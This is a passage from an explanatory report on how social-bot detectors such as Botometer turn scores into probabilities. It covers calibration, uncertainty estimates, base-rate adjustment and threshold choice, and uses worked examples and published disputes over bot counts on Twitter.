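With the low threshold, CSC can call an account a bot at a stated probability of 25%, even though that probability means the account is more likely to be human. A threshold of 0.5 would classify the most accounts correctly if the scores were perfectly calibrated, but on TwiBot-22 it lowered F1 from 0.594 to 0.436 because the detector missed many more bots. On TwiBot-20, where more than half of the accounts are bots, the best threshold was 0.48, and moving it to 0.5 lowered F1 only from 0.883 to 0.881. A threshold chosen on one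 collection can therefore work poorly on another, which Qian and colleagues list as an open problem.

All these figures measure agreement with TwiBot-22's labels, nearly all of which came from software. Feng and colleagues found that leaving out one of the models that produced the labels changed 5.2% of them, nearly all from human to bot. Such changes raise the observed share of bots on a reliability diagram. A probability of 30% from CSC is at best the chance that the labeling software would label the account a bot.

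### Averaging calibrated scores

CSC calibrates each model's scores and then averages them. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, except in trivial cases such as giving one forecast all the weight.

A small example shows why. Suppose 500 bots and 500 humans each get a text score and a network score of either 0.8 or 0.2. Of the accounts with a text score of 0.8, 80% are bots, and of those with 0.2, 20% are, so the text score is calibrated. The same is true of the network score. If the two are independent among bots and among humans, the results are:

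| Text and network scores | Bots | Humans | Average score | Share of bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 320 | 20 | 0.8 | 94% |
| One 0.8, the other 0.2 | 160 | 160 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 20 | 320 | 0.2 | 6% |

The average is too cautious whenever the two scores agree, and its ECE is 0.096 even though both inputs are perfectly calibrated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, explains that averages can become more underconfident as the individual forecasts become more diverse. This is a problem for bot detection, where developers combine text and network cues because they differ. If the cues overlap completely, their calibrated scores are the same and the average stays calibrated.

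Calibrating the average as well fixes this. In the example, Platt scaling with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 turns 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 into exactly the right probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a more flexible correction based on the beta distribution, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) studied it further. CSC doesn't calibrate its average, although doing so would require fitting only two more numbers.

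Averaging may therefore explain part of CSC's remaining error, as may a difference in the share of bots between the calibration data and the test set. A reliability diagram could help distinguish the two. Averaging pushes scores towards the middle, so the points lie above the diagonal at high scores and below it at low ones. If the test set has a higher share of bots, all the points lie above the diagonal.

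### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Even a calibrated score of 0.5 can arise for two reasons. The detector may have been trained on thousands of similar accounts, half of which were bots. More accounts of the same kind would not reduce this uncertainty in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty, although a new cue might. Alternatively, the detector may have been trained on hardly any similar accounts. This is uncertainty in the model, or epistemic uncertainty, and more labelled accounts would help. An investigator would want to know which kind of uncertainty is present before deciding whether to look for other evidence or a better detector.

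BotUmc, a detector from 2025, reports an uncertainty next to each prediction. Its network produces two amounts of evidence, *e*₁ for "bot" and *e*₂ for "human", and the uncertainty is

*U* = 2 ÷ (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + 2).

The probability of a bot is 0.5 whether each side has 50 units of evidence or one, but *U* is 0.02 with 50 units and 0.5 with one. *U* therefore reflects how little evidence the network has, which is closer to uncertainty in the model than in the data.

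BotUmc trains two graph neural networks on the same accounts, using text, profile data and links, and pushes them to produce different descriptions of each account. For each account, it keeps the prediction with the lower *U*. Training also penalizes confident mistakes.

On TwiBot-20, this selection raised F1 from 88.4% to 89.2% and accuracy from 86.8% to 87.6%, compared with using the better of the two networks for every account. The accuracy gain is about nine more accounts classified correctly in a test set of roughly 1,180. Yang, Hu and colleagues also found that predictions with lower uncertainty were more often correct, but they don't report calibration error. They used each collection's standard split into training and test accounts, so neither result was tested on a new population.

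### Declining to classify an account

A detector can also use its uncertainty to leave some accounts unclassified. *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian neural network to estimate uncertainty in the model separately from uncertainty in the data. Such a network has a range of plausible values for each of its weights, rather than one fixed value. For every account, the team drew 10,000 sets of weights and calculated a probability with each. The mean of these probabilities was the bot score, and their standard deviation measured uncertainty in the model. The network also learned to estimate uncertainty in the data as a separate output.

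The team combined the two into σ, the square root of the sum of their squares, and classified an account only if its score was more than 3σ from 0.5. The detector would classify an account with a score of 0.8 and a σ of 0.05, because the score is 0.3 from 0.5 and 3σ is only 0.15. If σ were 0.12, 3σ would be 0.36, and the detector would leave the account unclassified.

| Features | Accuracy on all accounts | Accuracy after withholding | Humans withheld | Bots withheld |
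|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOC (sequences of actions and types of content) | 92.5% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| Botometer's features | 93.9% | 97.2% | 10.3% | 12.1% |

Using only one kind of uncertainty gave most of the gain. With BLOC features, accuracy was 95.8% using only uncertainty in the model and 96.0% using only uncertainty in the data.

The figures imply that the detector would have classified about 70% of the withheld accounts correctly, so withholding them also discards many correct classifications. It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed to the improvement, because any detector can raise its accuracy by skipping accounts that score near 0.5, which are the hardest to classify. A fairer comparison would withhold the same number of accounts based only on how close their scores are to 0.5.

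The test accounts came from the same 14 older collections as the training accounts, with equal numbers of bots and humans. Giroux and colleagues also tested the models on 6,142 humans left over from balancing the data. The Bayesian network with BLOC features labelled 92% of them correctly, while an ordinary network labelled only 44% correctly, down from 91% on the humans in the main test set. A drop this large is strange if the leftover accounts were chosen at random. These accounts also came from the same collections, so they are not a new population.

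### A test on other collections

Wu, Peng and colleagues tested their 2025 detector, RMNP, on datasets it had not trained on. RMNP has separate parts for profile data, text and links. Each part produces a bell curve whose centre describes the account and whose width shows how uncertain that description is. RMNP multiplies the curves together, so narrower curves have more influence.

Another network estimates how reliable each kind of evidence is for a given account. Suppose the text curve is centred at −1, on the human side, and the link curve at +1, on the bot side, and both are equally wide. If the reliabilities are 0.2 for text and 0.6 for links, the combined centre is (−0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, on the bot side. This example leaves out a third curve, based on accounts in general, which has more influence when all the reliability estimates are low. During training, RMNP learns to lower the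 reliability of evidence that gives the wrong answer, such as text that a bot has copied from a person.

The table compares RMNP with a plain network that uses the same three kinds of data, trained and tested on the same collection:

| Collection | Accuracy, plain network | Accuracy, RMNP | NLL, plain network | NLL, RMNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 91.7% | 96.7% | 0.391 | 0.083 |
| TwiBot-20 | 85.9% | 87.0% | 0.340 | 0.313 |
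| MGTAB-22 | 91.3% | 92.7% | 0.211 | 0.184 |

Some of the drop in NLL must come from better classification, because accuracy also rose. Both text and network cues improved the probabilities. On MGTAB-22, NLL rose from 0.184 to 0.297 without text, to 0.265 without links and to 0.305 without profile data. The results without links varied a lot between training runs.

The team then trained RMNP on TwiBot-20 alone and tested it on all three collections. Its AUC was 0.93 on TwiBot-20, 0.65 on MGTAB-22 and 0.50 on Cresci-15, where it did no better than guessing. But its predictions were more uncertain on the two collections it had not been trained on, and its NLL there was lower than the plain network's. The higher uncertainty was therefore some warning that the scores on those collections were unreliable.

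Wu and colleagues measured this uncertainty by the entropy of the final probability, which is highest at 0.5 whatever the cause. A user could not tell from the entropy whether an account was of an unfamiliar kind or merely ambiguous. They compared the uncertainty of only 100 bots from each collection and no humans, so it remains unknown whether people in an unfamiliar population would get scores near 0.5 or be confidently misclassified as bots.

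## How likely is it that a flagged account is a bot?

A detector flags an account when its score is above the threshold. The chance that a flagged account is a bot is the detector's precision, which depends on both the detector and the base rate, the share of all accounts that are bots. If bots are rare, a good detector can still flag more humans than bots, even if it flags only a small fraction of the humans.

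### Bayes' rule

Suppose a share π of the accounts are bots, and the detector has a recall of *r* and a false positive rate of *f*. It then correctly flags a share *r*π of all accounts and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − π). Bayes' rule divides the flagged bots by everything flagged:

P(bot | flagged) = *r*π ÷ [*r*π + *f*(1 − π)].

In 2017, Varol and colleagues found that Botometer wrongly flagged 15% of humans and missed 11% of bots, so *f* is 0.15 and *r* is 0.89. With those rates, 10,000 accounts would give these results:

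| Base rate | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Chance that a flagged account is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,450 of 5,000 | 750 of 5,000 | 86% |
| 15% | 1,335 of 1,500 | 1,275 of 8,500 | 51% |
| 5% | 445 of 500 | 1,425 of 9,500 | 24% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A flag always multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by *r* ÷ *f*, or about 5.9. At a base rate of 15%, that turns odds of 15 to 85 into about 89 to 85.

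Varol and colleagues measured these error rates on accounts drawn evenly from the whole range of scores, so high-scoring humans were far more common in the sample than on Twitter. The false positive rate for typical accounts was therefore probably below 15%, and precision may have been higher than in the table. But the sample also had relatively few low-scoring accounts, so it may have missed some bots that looked human.

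Newer detectors can do much better. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) gives error rates for three random forests on 730 test accounts. The last three columns apply Bayes' rule to them:

| Model | False positive rate | Recall | Precision at 50% bots | At 15% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 13.0% | 67.8% | 84% | 48% | 22% |
| Behaviour | 3.4% | 88.2% | 96% | 82% | 58% |
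| Both | 2.2% | 89.8% | 98% | 88% | 68% |

Adding content to behaviour hardly changed recall, but at a base rate of 5% it raised precision by ten percentage points, almost entirely by reducing false positives. The 2.2% false positive rate is based on only nine flagged humans out of 416, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. At a base rate of 5%, precision would be 83% if the false positive rate were 1% and 54% if it were 4%, and it could be lower still on accounts from another source.

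### Adjusting a probability to a new base rate

A calibrated score has the same problem. Suppose a collection has 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans, and 80 of the bots and 20 of the humans score 0.8. The score is calibrated for this collection because 80% of the accounts with that score are bots. In a population of 1,500 bots and 8,500 humans, the same detector would give 0.8 to 120 bots and 170 humans, so only 41% of the accounts with that score would be bots.

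If *p* is a calibrated probability from a collection in which a share π₀ of accounts are bots, the probability at a base rate of π is

*p*′ = *p*(π ÷ π₀) ÷ [*p*(π ÷ π₀) + (1 − *p*)(1 − π) ÷ (1 − π₀)].

For a collection with equal numbers of bots and humans, this gives:

| Calibrated probability | At a base rate of 15% | At a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 5% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 61% | 32% |
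| 99% | 95% | 84% |

The adjusted probability also depends on π₀, the share of bots in the calibration data. If Yang and colleagues calibrated Botometer's version 3 on all its training accounts, 65% of which were bots, an 80% probability would fall to 28% at a base rate of 15%. With a π₀ of 50%, it would fall to 41%.

Adjusting a high score for the base rate can also magnify small errors in it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that an error stays the same size in log odds after the adjustment but may become larger or smaller as a probability. For example, scores of 98% and 99% on a balanced collection become 72% and 84% at a base rate of 5%, so a one-point difference grows to 12 points.

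*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the adjustment by assuming that the data within each class have the same distribution in both populations. In the example, 8% of bots and 2% of humans score 0.8 in both populations, and only the numbers of bots and humans differ. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives the same formula but reverses the assumption, stating that the probability of each class given the data is unchanged, which would make the adjustment unnecessary.

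Adjusting for the base rate assumes that the score distributions for bots and for humans stay the same from one group of accounts to another, and this assumption often fails. Botometer gave almost all of the fox8 bots low scores, unlike the bots it usually detects. Scores for humans also vary between groups. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that in May 2019 Botometer misclassified as bots 10.5% of NASA-related accounts and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa. With a recall of 89% and a base rate of 15%, precision would be 60% at the NASA false positive rate and 30% at the dpa rate. Changing the base rate in the formula cannot correct for this difference.

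### Botometer's Complete Automation Probability

The Complete Automation Probability (CAP) in Botometer's version 3 comes from Bayes' rule. In their 2019 paper, Yang and colleagues define it for an account with score *S* as

P(bot | *S*) = P(*S* | bot)π ÷ [P(*S* | bot)π + P(*S* | human)(1 − π)],

with π, the prior, set to 0.15. A prior is the probability that an account is a bot before anyone looks at its score. P(*S* | bot) is the height at *S* of a curve that describes the scores of labelled bots, and P(*S* | human) is the height of the corresponding curve for humans. If the bot curve is four times as high as the human curve at some score, CAP is 41%.

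After trying three other methods, Yang and colleagues fitted the two curves with Bernstein polynomials of degree 40, which are flexible and stay within the range from 0 to 1. Sorting the scores into bins had produced sudden jumps, because the random forest's scores come in steps. Kernel density estimation, a common smoothing method, usually assumes that values have no upper or lower limit, which distorts the curves near 0 and 1. The beta distribution has the right limits but fitted badly, probably because the human curve peaks near 0 rather than at it.

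The analysis uses raw scores because calibration would not change the ratio of the two curves. Accounts with the same raw score still share a score after Platt scaling.

The bot curve depends on which bots the developers had collected. About 77% of the labelled bots in the 2019 paper came from two sources, the honeypot and a set of accounts advertising pornography. Bots in a political debate may get quite different scores from these, and CAP would then be wrong even with the right prior.

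### At a given score, or at that score and above?

The definition of CAP changed in September 2020. Indiana University's *Botometer V4* (2020) announced that CAP was now cumulative, covering accounts with the given score or higher. The 2019 paper by Yang and colleagues defines CAP for accounts at exactly the given score, while their 2022 tutorial uses the newer definition.

An invented population of 10,000 accounts, 15% of them bots, shows the difference:

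| Score | Bots | Humans | Share of bots in this band | Share of bots in this band and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 300 | 40% | 63% |
| 0 to 0.7 | 550 | 7,950 | 6% | 15% |

An account scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 is more likely to be human than a bot, but its cumulative figure is 63% because that figure includes accounts with higher scores. The cumulative version suits a researcher choosing a threshold, since it is the precision at that threshold. Someone looking up one account needs the 2019 version, because the cumulative figure will usually be too high and can't fall below the base rate, even for an account with a score of 0.

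The tutorial misuses "false positive rate" when it explains CAP. In its example, a raw score of 0.96 has a CAP of 90%, and the tutorial calls the remaining 10% the false positive rate. When bots are rare, the share of flagged accounts that are human can be very different from the false positive rate, which is the share of humans who are flagged. At a threshold of 0.9 in the table, the detector flags 450 bots and 50 humans. Humans are 10% of the flagged accounts, but the false positive rate is 50 ÷ 8,500, or 0.6%. If the false positive rate were 10%, the detector would wrongly flag 850 humans, and precision would be only 35%.

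### Using a detector to set its own prior

The 15% prior came from Botometer itself. It is the upper end of Varol and colleagues' estimate of 9% to 15%, which they got by counting the accounts that earlier models scored above a threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil object that nobody had checked the flagged accounts by hand.

A count of flagged accounts includes false positives. At the 2017 error rates, Botometer would flag 15% of accounts even in a population with no bots. Twitter had some bots, and the false positive rate for typical accounts was probably lower, but we can't tell from the count alone how many flagged accounts were bots. If the true base rate was 5%, an account with a version 3 complete automation probability (CAP) of 50% had only a 23% chance of being a bot.

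Gallwitz and Kreil extend this criticism to studies that estimate the share of bots by counting accounts above a threshold. To make as few errors as possible, a detector should flag an account only if

πP(*S* | bot) > (1 − π)P(*S* | human).

If scores are calibrated on equal numbers of bots and humans, an account is more likely to be a bot than a human when its score is above 1 − π, where π is the base rate of bots in the population being studied. That threshold is 0.5 at a base rate of 50%, 0.85 at 15% and 0.95 at 5%. Choosing a threshold is therefore much like assuming a base rate, even though the base rate is what the study is trying to measure. A researcher may also choose a high threshold to avoid labeling real people as bots, so the threshold doesn't always reflect an assumed base rate.

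*Brexit and bots*, a study of automated accounts during a UK election, labelled unverified accounts as bots if their CAP was at least 0.43. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the top 7% of users would count as bots, which means they assumed that share rather than measuring it. They used Botometer version 4, in which CAP is cumulative, so by Botometer's estimate more than half of the accounts at or above the cut-off would be human. The researchers report that other thresholds changed the number of bots but not the group's observed behaviour.

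Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that a detector can estimate the base rate reliably only if bots and humans have almost completely different scores. That goes too far. A researcher who knows the error rates can subtract the expected false positives:

π = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

If Botometer flags 26.1% of accounts, the 2017 error rates imply that 15% are bots. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that this method works well when score distributions within each class stay the same. But if the false positive rate in the new population is 20% instead of 15%, the true share of bots is 9%. Researchers therefore need hand-labelled accounts from the population they are studying, or at least good evidence that the old error rates still apply.

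### Choosing a prior for a particular account

The share of bots varies by topic, so a single prior for all of Twitter cannot suit every topic. *BotPercent* estimated that bots made up an average of 6.9% of users discussing immigration between 2012 and 2022, with a peak in spring 2017, around the time of Donald Trump's travel ban. Among users who interacted with two of Elon Musk's polls, the estimate was 8% to 14%. At Botometer's 2017 error rates, an account flagged in the immigration debate would have a 31% chance of being a bot, and one flagged among the poll users would have a 34% to 49% chance.

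These priors also come from detectors, so they share some of the problems described above. In tests on communities where half of the accounts were bots, BotPercent overestimated the share by 3.9%, or by 23.8% without calibration. Its accuracy in communities without labels is unknown.

The prior also depends on why someone is checking the account. Yang and colleagues suggest a higher prior for a sample of suspicious accounts. People who look up their own accounts already know whether those accounts are bots, so a high score should not change their minds.

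Elmas compared accounts that the public checked on Botometer with a background sample of Twitter accounts. The checked accounts had a median of 591 followers, compared with 154 in the background sample, and were about twice as old. They also tended to be more active when people checked them. On the day of the first check, 23.9% of them appeared in a 1% sample of tweets, compared with 16.5% on other days. Checked accounts are clearly not a random sample, so the share of bots on Twitter as a whole may not be the right prior for them.

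Accounts that many people suspected had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended. This suggests that bots were more common among them, but it does not provide a prior, because the scores came from Botometer and Twitter suspends people as well as bots.

Raising the prior because an account looks suspicious can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an account posts so often that an investigator raises the prior from 15% to 40%. If Botometer then flags it, the usual error rates give a probability of 80%. But Botometer also measures posting frequency, so it may wrongly flag a much larger share of humans who post this often. If it flags 95% of the bots and 40% of the humans in that group, the correct probability is 61%.

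### Repeated scores are not independent evidence

If Botometer flagged an account once a week for three weeks, a user might multiply the odds that it is a bot by 5.9 each time. At a base rate of 15%, this would raise the probability from 51% after one flag to 97% after three. The calculation is valid only if the detector's errors are independent from week to week, which is very unlikely.

Botometer's full model used an account's 200 most recent posts. The account in the 2022 tutorial posted about 16 times a week, so two scores a week apart would share about 184 posts. Even after the 12-plus weeks needed to replace all 200, the person's profile, contacts and writing habits may be much the same, and the detector could make the same mistake. Rechecking an archived score in Botometer X provides no new evidence, because Indiana University doesn't recalculate it.

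Using another version does not solve the problem, because detectors that share training data can agree by learning from the same wrong labels. Varol and colleagues found that models trained on different mixtures of their two collections gave highly correlated scores. Indiana University also reports a correlation between the scores of BotometerLite and the full model, which share some training data.

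*On the Stability of BotHunter Scores* (Ng, Robertson and Carley, 2021) examines another detector and recommends a threshold of 0.70. Stable scores are useful because they keep an account's label from switching repeatedly between "bot" and "human". But stable scores can still be wrong, as when a detector gives the same person 0.8 every week.

Further evidence about a flagged account should multiply the odds that it is a bot by how many times more common that evidence is among flagged bots than among flagged humans. Suppose the account posts at exactly the same minute of every hour, as do 60% of flagged bots and 20% of flagged humans. The odds then triple, and the probability that it is a bot rises from 51% to 76%.

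## What goes wrong when scores are used as evidence?

In most studies that count bots, researchers collect accounts that posted about some topic, run them through Botometer, choose a threshold and report every account scoring above it as a bot. Readers can rarely check the result, because few researchers publish the list of accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil asked several teams for their lists and got the full data from only one.

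### Three months of daily scores

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, nearly half of them clear-cut humans or bots. They scored the accounts every day from March to June 2019 with version 3, producing 374,724 scores. The clear-cut humans were 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The clear-cut bots were 928 "new bots", many of them from Botwiki, an online collection of creative bots, and 27 German-language bots. Varol and colleagues had labelled the other 2,161 accounts by hand, and Botometer had been trained on them.

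Besides AUC, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. This area depends on the share of bots (the base rate), and random scores would give an area about equal to that share. They calculated the area for the original accounts and again after resampling each group so that 15% of the accounts were bots.

| Accounts | AUC | Precision-recall area, original mix | Precision-recall area, 15% bots |
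|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| US politicians and new bots | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| German politicians and new bots | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| German politicians and German bots | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Hand-labelled accounts | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

For all accounts together, the AUC stayed the same when the share of bots dropped from 40% to 15%, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

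Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data support the conclusion that Botometer worked worse on these German politicians, but not their broader conclusion that it works worse in German. The second and third rows of the table contain the same bots, so the whole difference comes from the politicians. The "universal" score used here also ignores the wording of posts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found that most had hardly tweeted during the period. Only one showed any automation, because she had linked her Facebook account to Twitter.

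The US result may also overstate Botometer's accuracy. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave 47% of Congress members on Twitter a score above 0.5 in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the results for German politicians better indicate how version 3 scored human accounts outside its training data.

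The "English" score, which uses wording, gave an AUC of 0.82 for distinguishing German politicians from new bots, up from 0.77. Most of those bots tweet in English, so the detector may have been separating two languages. With German bots instead, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.68, although 27 bots are too few to measure the drop precisely.

### Precision at the thresholds researchers used

A researcher who counts bots has to pick one threshold, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also reported precision and recall at two cut-offs from published studies, a score of 0.76 and a Complete Automation Probability (CAP) of 0.25. The last column of this table follows from their figures and the 15% base rate.

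| Cut-off and accounts | Precision | Recall | Share of all accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.76, all accounts | 59% | 20% | 5.1% |
| Score of 0.76, German politicians and new bots | 24% | 10% | 6.3% |
| CAP of 0.25, all accounts | 55% | 29% | 7.9% |
| CAP of 0.25, German politicians and new bots | 30% | 18% | 9.0% |

Bots made up 15% of the accounts in every row, but a researcher would have reported between 5% and 9%. The count was higher for the German politicians' group, even though the detector found fewer of the bots there, because the extra false positives outnumbered the extra bots it missed. A higher count in one group is therefore poor evidence that it has more bots than another.

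The figures for all accounts imply that the high threshold of 0.76 kept Botometer's false positive rate low, at about 2.5% of humans. But humans so outnumbered bots that they still made up 41% of the flagged accounts.

The label also depended on the day an account was scored. At a threshold of 0.76, 27.2% of the new bots scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another. So did 7.4% of the German politicians but only 0.6% of the US ones. With a CAP threshold of 0.25, the figures were 37.5%, 10.7% and 1%. Two teams that scored the same accounts a month apart could get noticeably different lists of bots.

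Version 4 came out shortly before Rauchfleisch and Kaiser published, and they acknowledge that it performed better overall. Its developers added many of the politicians and bots from their study to its training data, so those accounts can no longer be used to test it independently.

### How the threshold can decide the finding

Published thresholds vary widely. Pew Research Center used a score of 0.43, and Keller and Klinger used 0.76 in a study of German parties' followers. A study of tweets about mass shootings used a CAP of 0.25, which is on a different scale. If scores were calibrated on equal numbers of bots and humans, that CAP would correspond to a score of about 0.65, which is stricter than Pew's threshold. Yang and colleagues wrote in a 2022 tutorial that 0.5 is the most common choice and that some researchers use 0.7 or 0.8.

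In one example from the tutorial, the choice of threshold reverses the result. Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies, SHIB and FLOKI, and 2,000 about Apple stock. They kept the English-speaking accounts and compared the proportion of tweets that came from likely bots. At a threshold of 0.5, SHIB had the highest proportion and Apple the lowest. At 0.7, Apple had the highest, and the two cryptocurrencies no longer differed significantly.

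Both results come from the same scores. Many of the accounts that tweeted about cryptocurrencies scored around 0.6, while the Apple tweets included more from accounts that scored close to 1. A study that used only one threshold would have reported only one of these results. The significance tests are also doubtful because they treat tweets as independent, although some accounts posted many of them. One account that repeatedly posted the same advertisement produced a visible spike in the scores for both cryptocurrencies.

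### Parliamentarians, Nobel laureates and journalists

*The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a 2019 opinion piece by Gallwitz and Kreil in the German newspaper Tagesspiegel, argued that there was no evidence that social bots exist. They had run lists of known people through Botometer with a threshold of 0.5. It flagged as bots 60 of 515 accounts of members of the German parliament, 7 of 68 Nobel laureates and a third of 396 employees of the news agency dpa. They also wrote to the three highest-scoring followers of a Berlin research institute and received replies from all three, a professor in Israel, a scientist in England and a publisher's reader in Germany.

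Yang and colleagues argue that critics are cherry-picking when they select small groups with high error rates and then dismiss all bot detection. Cresci and colleagues add that social media teams often run public figures' accounts, which makes those accounts unlike most others.

The objection is fair for these lists. An error rate measured on dpa staff applies only to dpa staff, and anyone who can choose the list can make a detector look good or bad. But the lists do show that errors are unevenly distributed, which matters a lot to a researcher who studies journalists.

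But the objection doesn't apply to one test in Gallwitz and Kreil's 2022 paper. For that test, they started with accounts that published research had counted as bots, rather than with known humans. Dunn and colleagues, who had studied the spread of vaccine-critical tweets in the United States, gave Gallwitz and Kreil their list of the 197,971 accounts that scored above 0.5, just under 4% of the 5.1 million scored. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account, which gave them 132, of which 11 no longer existed. They judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation, and the other five to be harmless bots, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs.

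The people included a paediatrician in California, a medical student in Rwanda and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were on the list because they had retweeted a post containing the word "vaccinations". The post was an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog.

The result undermines the bot count more than it undermines the detector. If nearly all 5.1 million accounts were human, Botometer wrongly flagged only about 4% of them, a much lower rate than for the Nobel laureates. Precision was still just 4% because there were so few bots to find. Twitter removes bots, so the 11 missing accounts are the ones most likely to have been bots. If all 11 were, precision would rise to 12%.

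Gallwitz and Kreil report that two independent teams also found few or no bots when they checked accounts themselves. One examined 500 random users in the debate about wearing masks and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29. The other checked 68 flagged accounts out of 675 in a vaccine study and found that one was automated. Both teams were trying to clean their data and had no objection to bot research.

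### How far the criticism goes

Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated Keller and Klinger's study of German party followers, which had found that 9.9% of followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019, with the same threshold of 0.76, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. A change in Botometer is a more likely explanation than a fivefold rise in bots. Botometer had moved to version 3 between the two studies and now calibrated its scores, so a score of 0.76 no longer meant the same thing.

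Researchers examined 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to get a score near the maximum. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017.

This result does not justify their conclusion that the best guess for the number of bots among the parties' followers is zero. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts were bots, a sample of 109 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none, and 2.7% of 270,572 is more than 7,000 accounts. They also did not check any low-scoring accounts, which would include any bots that Botometer missed.

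Cresci and colleagues also object to the labels. They accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their criteria within one study without publishing a rubric, for example by counting accounts that post through outside apps as human. Some of those accounts might be bots under the broad definition, but that would change little here. Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight such accounts in the party sample, including six that had posted at least once through a mobile game. Counting all eight as bots would still leave 101 false positives out of 109.

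Gallwitz and Kreil's broadest claim is that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed" and that they have yet to see a credible malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues reply that a study of one detector cannot justify a conclusion about all of them, and that platforms have removed malicious accounts that researchers identified. They are right, and the fox8 botnet is a credible example. But Botometer missed almost all of it, so fox8 is not evidence that counts based on Botometer are accurate.

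Cresci and colleagues also point to a 2014 warning about stock manipulation that the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued after academic work on bots. The warning shows that regulators took the research seriously, but neither it nor the removals can validate a statement such as "10% of these followers are bots". That requires checking the accounts behind the number, and the results of such checks have mostly been poor.

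### How many accounts on Twitter were bots?

The most quoted estimate of the share of accounts that are bots, 9% to 15%, comes from Varol and colleagues. A model trained on the old honeypot bots gave 9%, and one trained on the newer hand-labelled accounts gave up to 15%, so the range is not a margin of error. The estimate covers only English-language accounts that had posted at least 200 times in total and at least 90 times in three months, which leaves out people who mainly read.

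*Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) analysed every tweet from a single day and found that nearly 20% of the 40 million active accounts scored above 0.5 on BotometerLite. This figure is a count of scores, with no correction for errors. According to the paper, a fair assessment would require access to Twitter's internal data.

The correction for known error rates, described in the previous section, can change such a count a great deal. This table applies it with Botometer's 2017 recall of 89% and three false positive rates, of which 15% is the 2017 figure:

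| Share flagged | True share if the false positive rate is 10% | If it is 15% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 0% | impossible |
| 26.1% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| 33.3% | 30% | 25% | 19% |

"Impossible" means that the formula gives a negative number, a sign that the error rates do not fit the population. The 2017 error rates give zero or less when applied to Varol and colleagues' own estimate that 9% to 15% of active accounts were bots. Twitter had some bots, so the false positive rate among ordinary active accounts must have been below 15%.

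Even at a strict threshold, error rates measured on one set of accounts can give a misleading estimate of the share of bots in another. At a threshold of 0.76, recall across all accounts in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data was 20% and the false positive rate was about 2.5%. Applying these rates to the German politicians' group, where 6.3% of accounts were flagged, gives an estimate of 22% bots, while the true share was 15%.

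An inflated bot count can lead to a political claim. *BotPercent* estimated that 8% to 14% of the users who interacted with two of Elon Musk's polls were bots, and concluded that bots could have changed both outcomes. The first poll, on whether to let Donald Trump back on Twitter, ended 51.8% to 48.2%, so bots that cast 4% of the votes could have decided it. The second, on whether Musk should step down as chief executive, ended 57.5% to 42.5%. Even if bots had cast 14% of those votes, all for the winning side, it would still have led by 43.5 to 42.5 without them. The estimate also describes users who liked, shared or commented on the polls rather than voters, because nobody outside Twitter could see who had voted.

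### The Musk–Twitter dispute

The best-known use of a bot score as evidence came in 2022, when Musk tried to withdraw from his $44 billion purchase of Twitter. Twitter had told investors that fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" were false or spam accounts. Musk's side argued that the real figure was at least twice that.

According to the Musk Parties' *Defendants’ Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff’s Verified Complaint* (2022), Botometer suggested in early July that a third of "visible" accounts, those that publicly tweet, retweet or like, were false or spam, and visible accounts made up about 30% of daily users. Even if every other account was genuine, 10% of daily users would be false or spam. The filing calls this figure a conservative floor and describes the results as preliminary.

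In its reply, Twitter (2022) objected that the data included many accounts that it didn't count as daily users and left out most of the ones it did. Botometer is designed to detect automation, but Twitter's rules allow many automated accounts, such as earthquake alerts. Musk's side had also not stated the threshold it used, so nobody could check the result.

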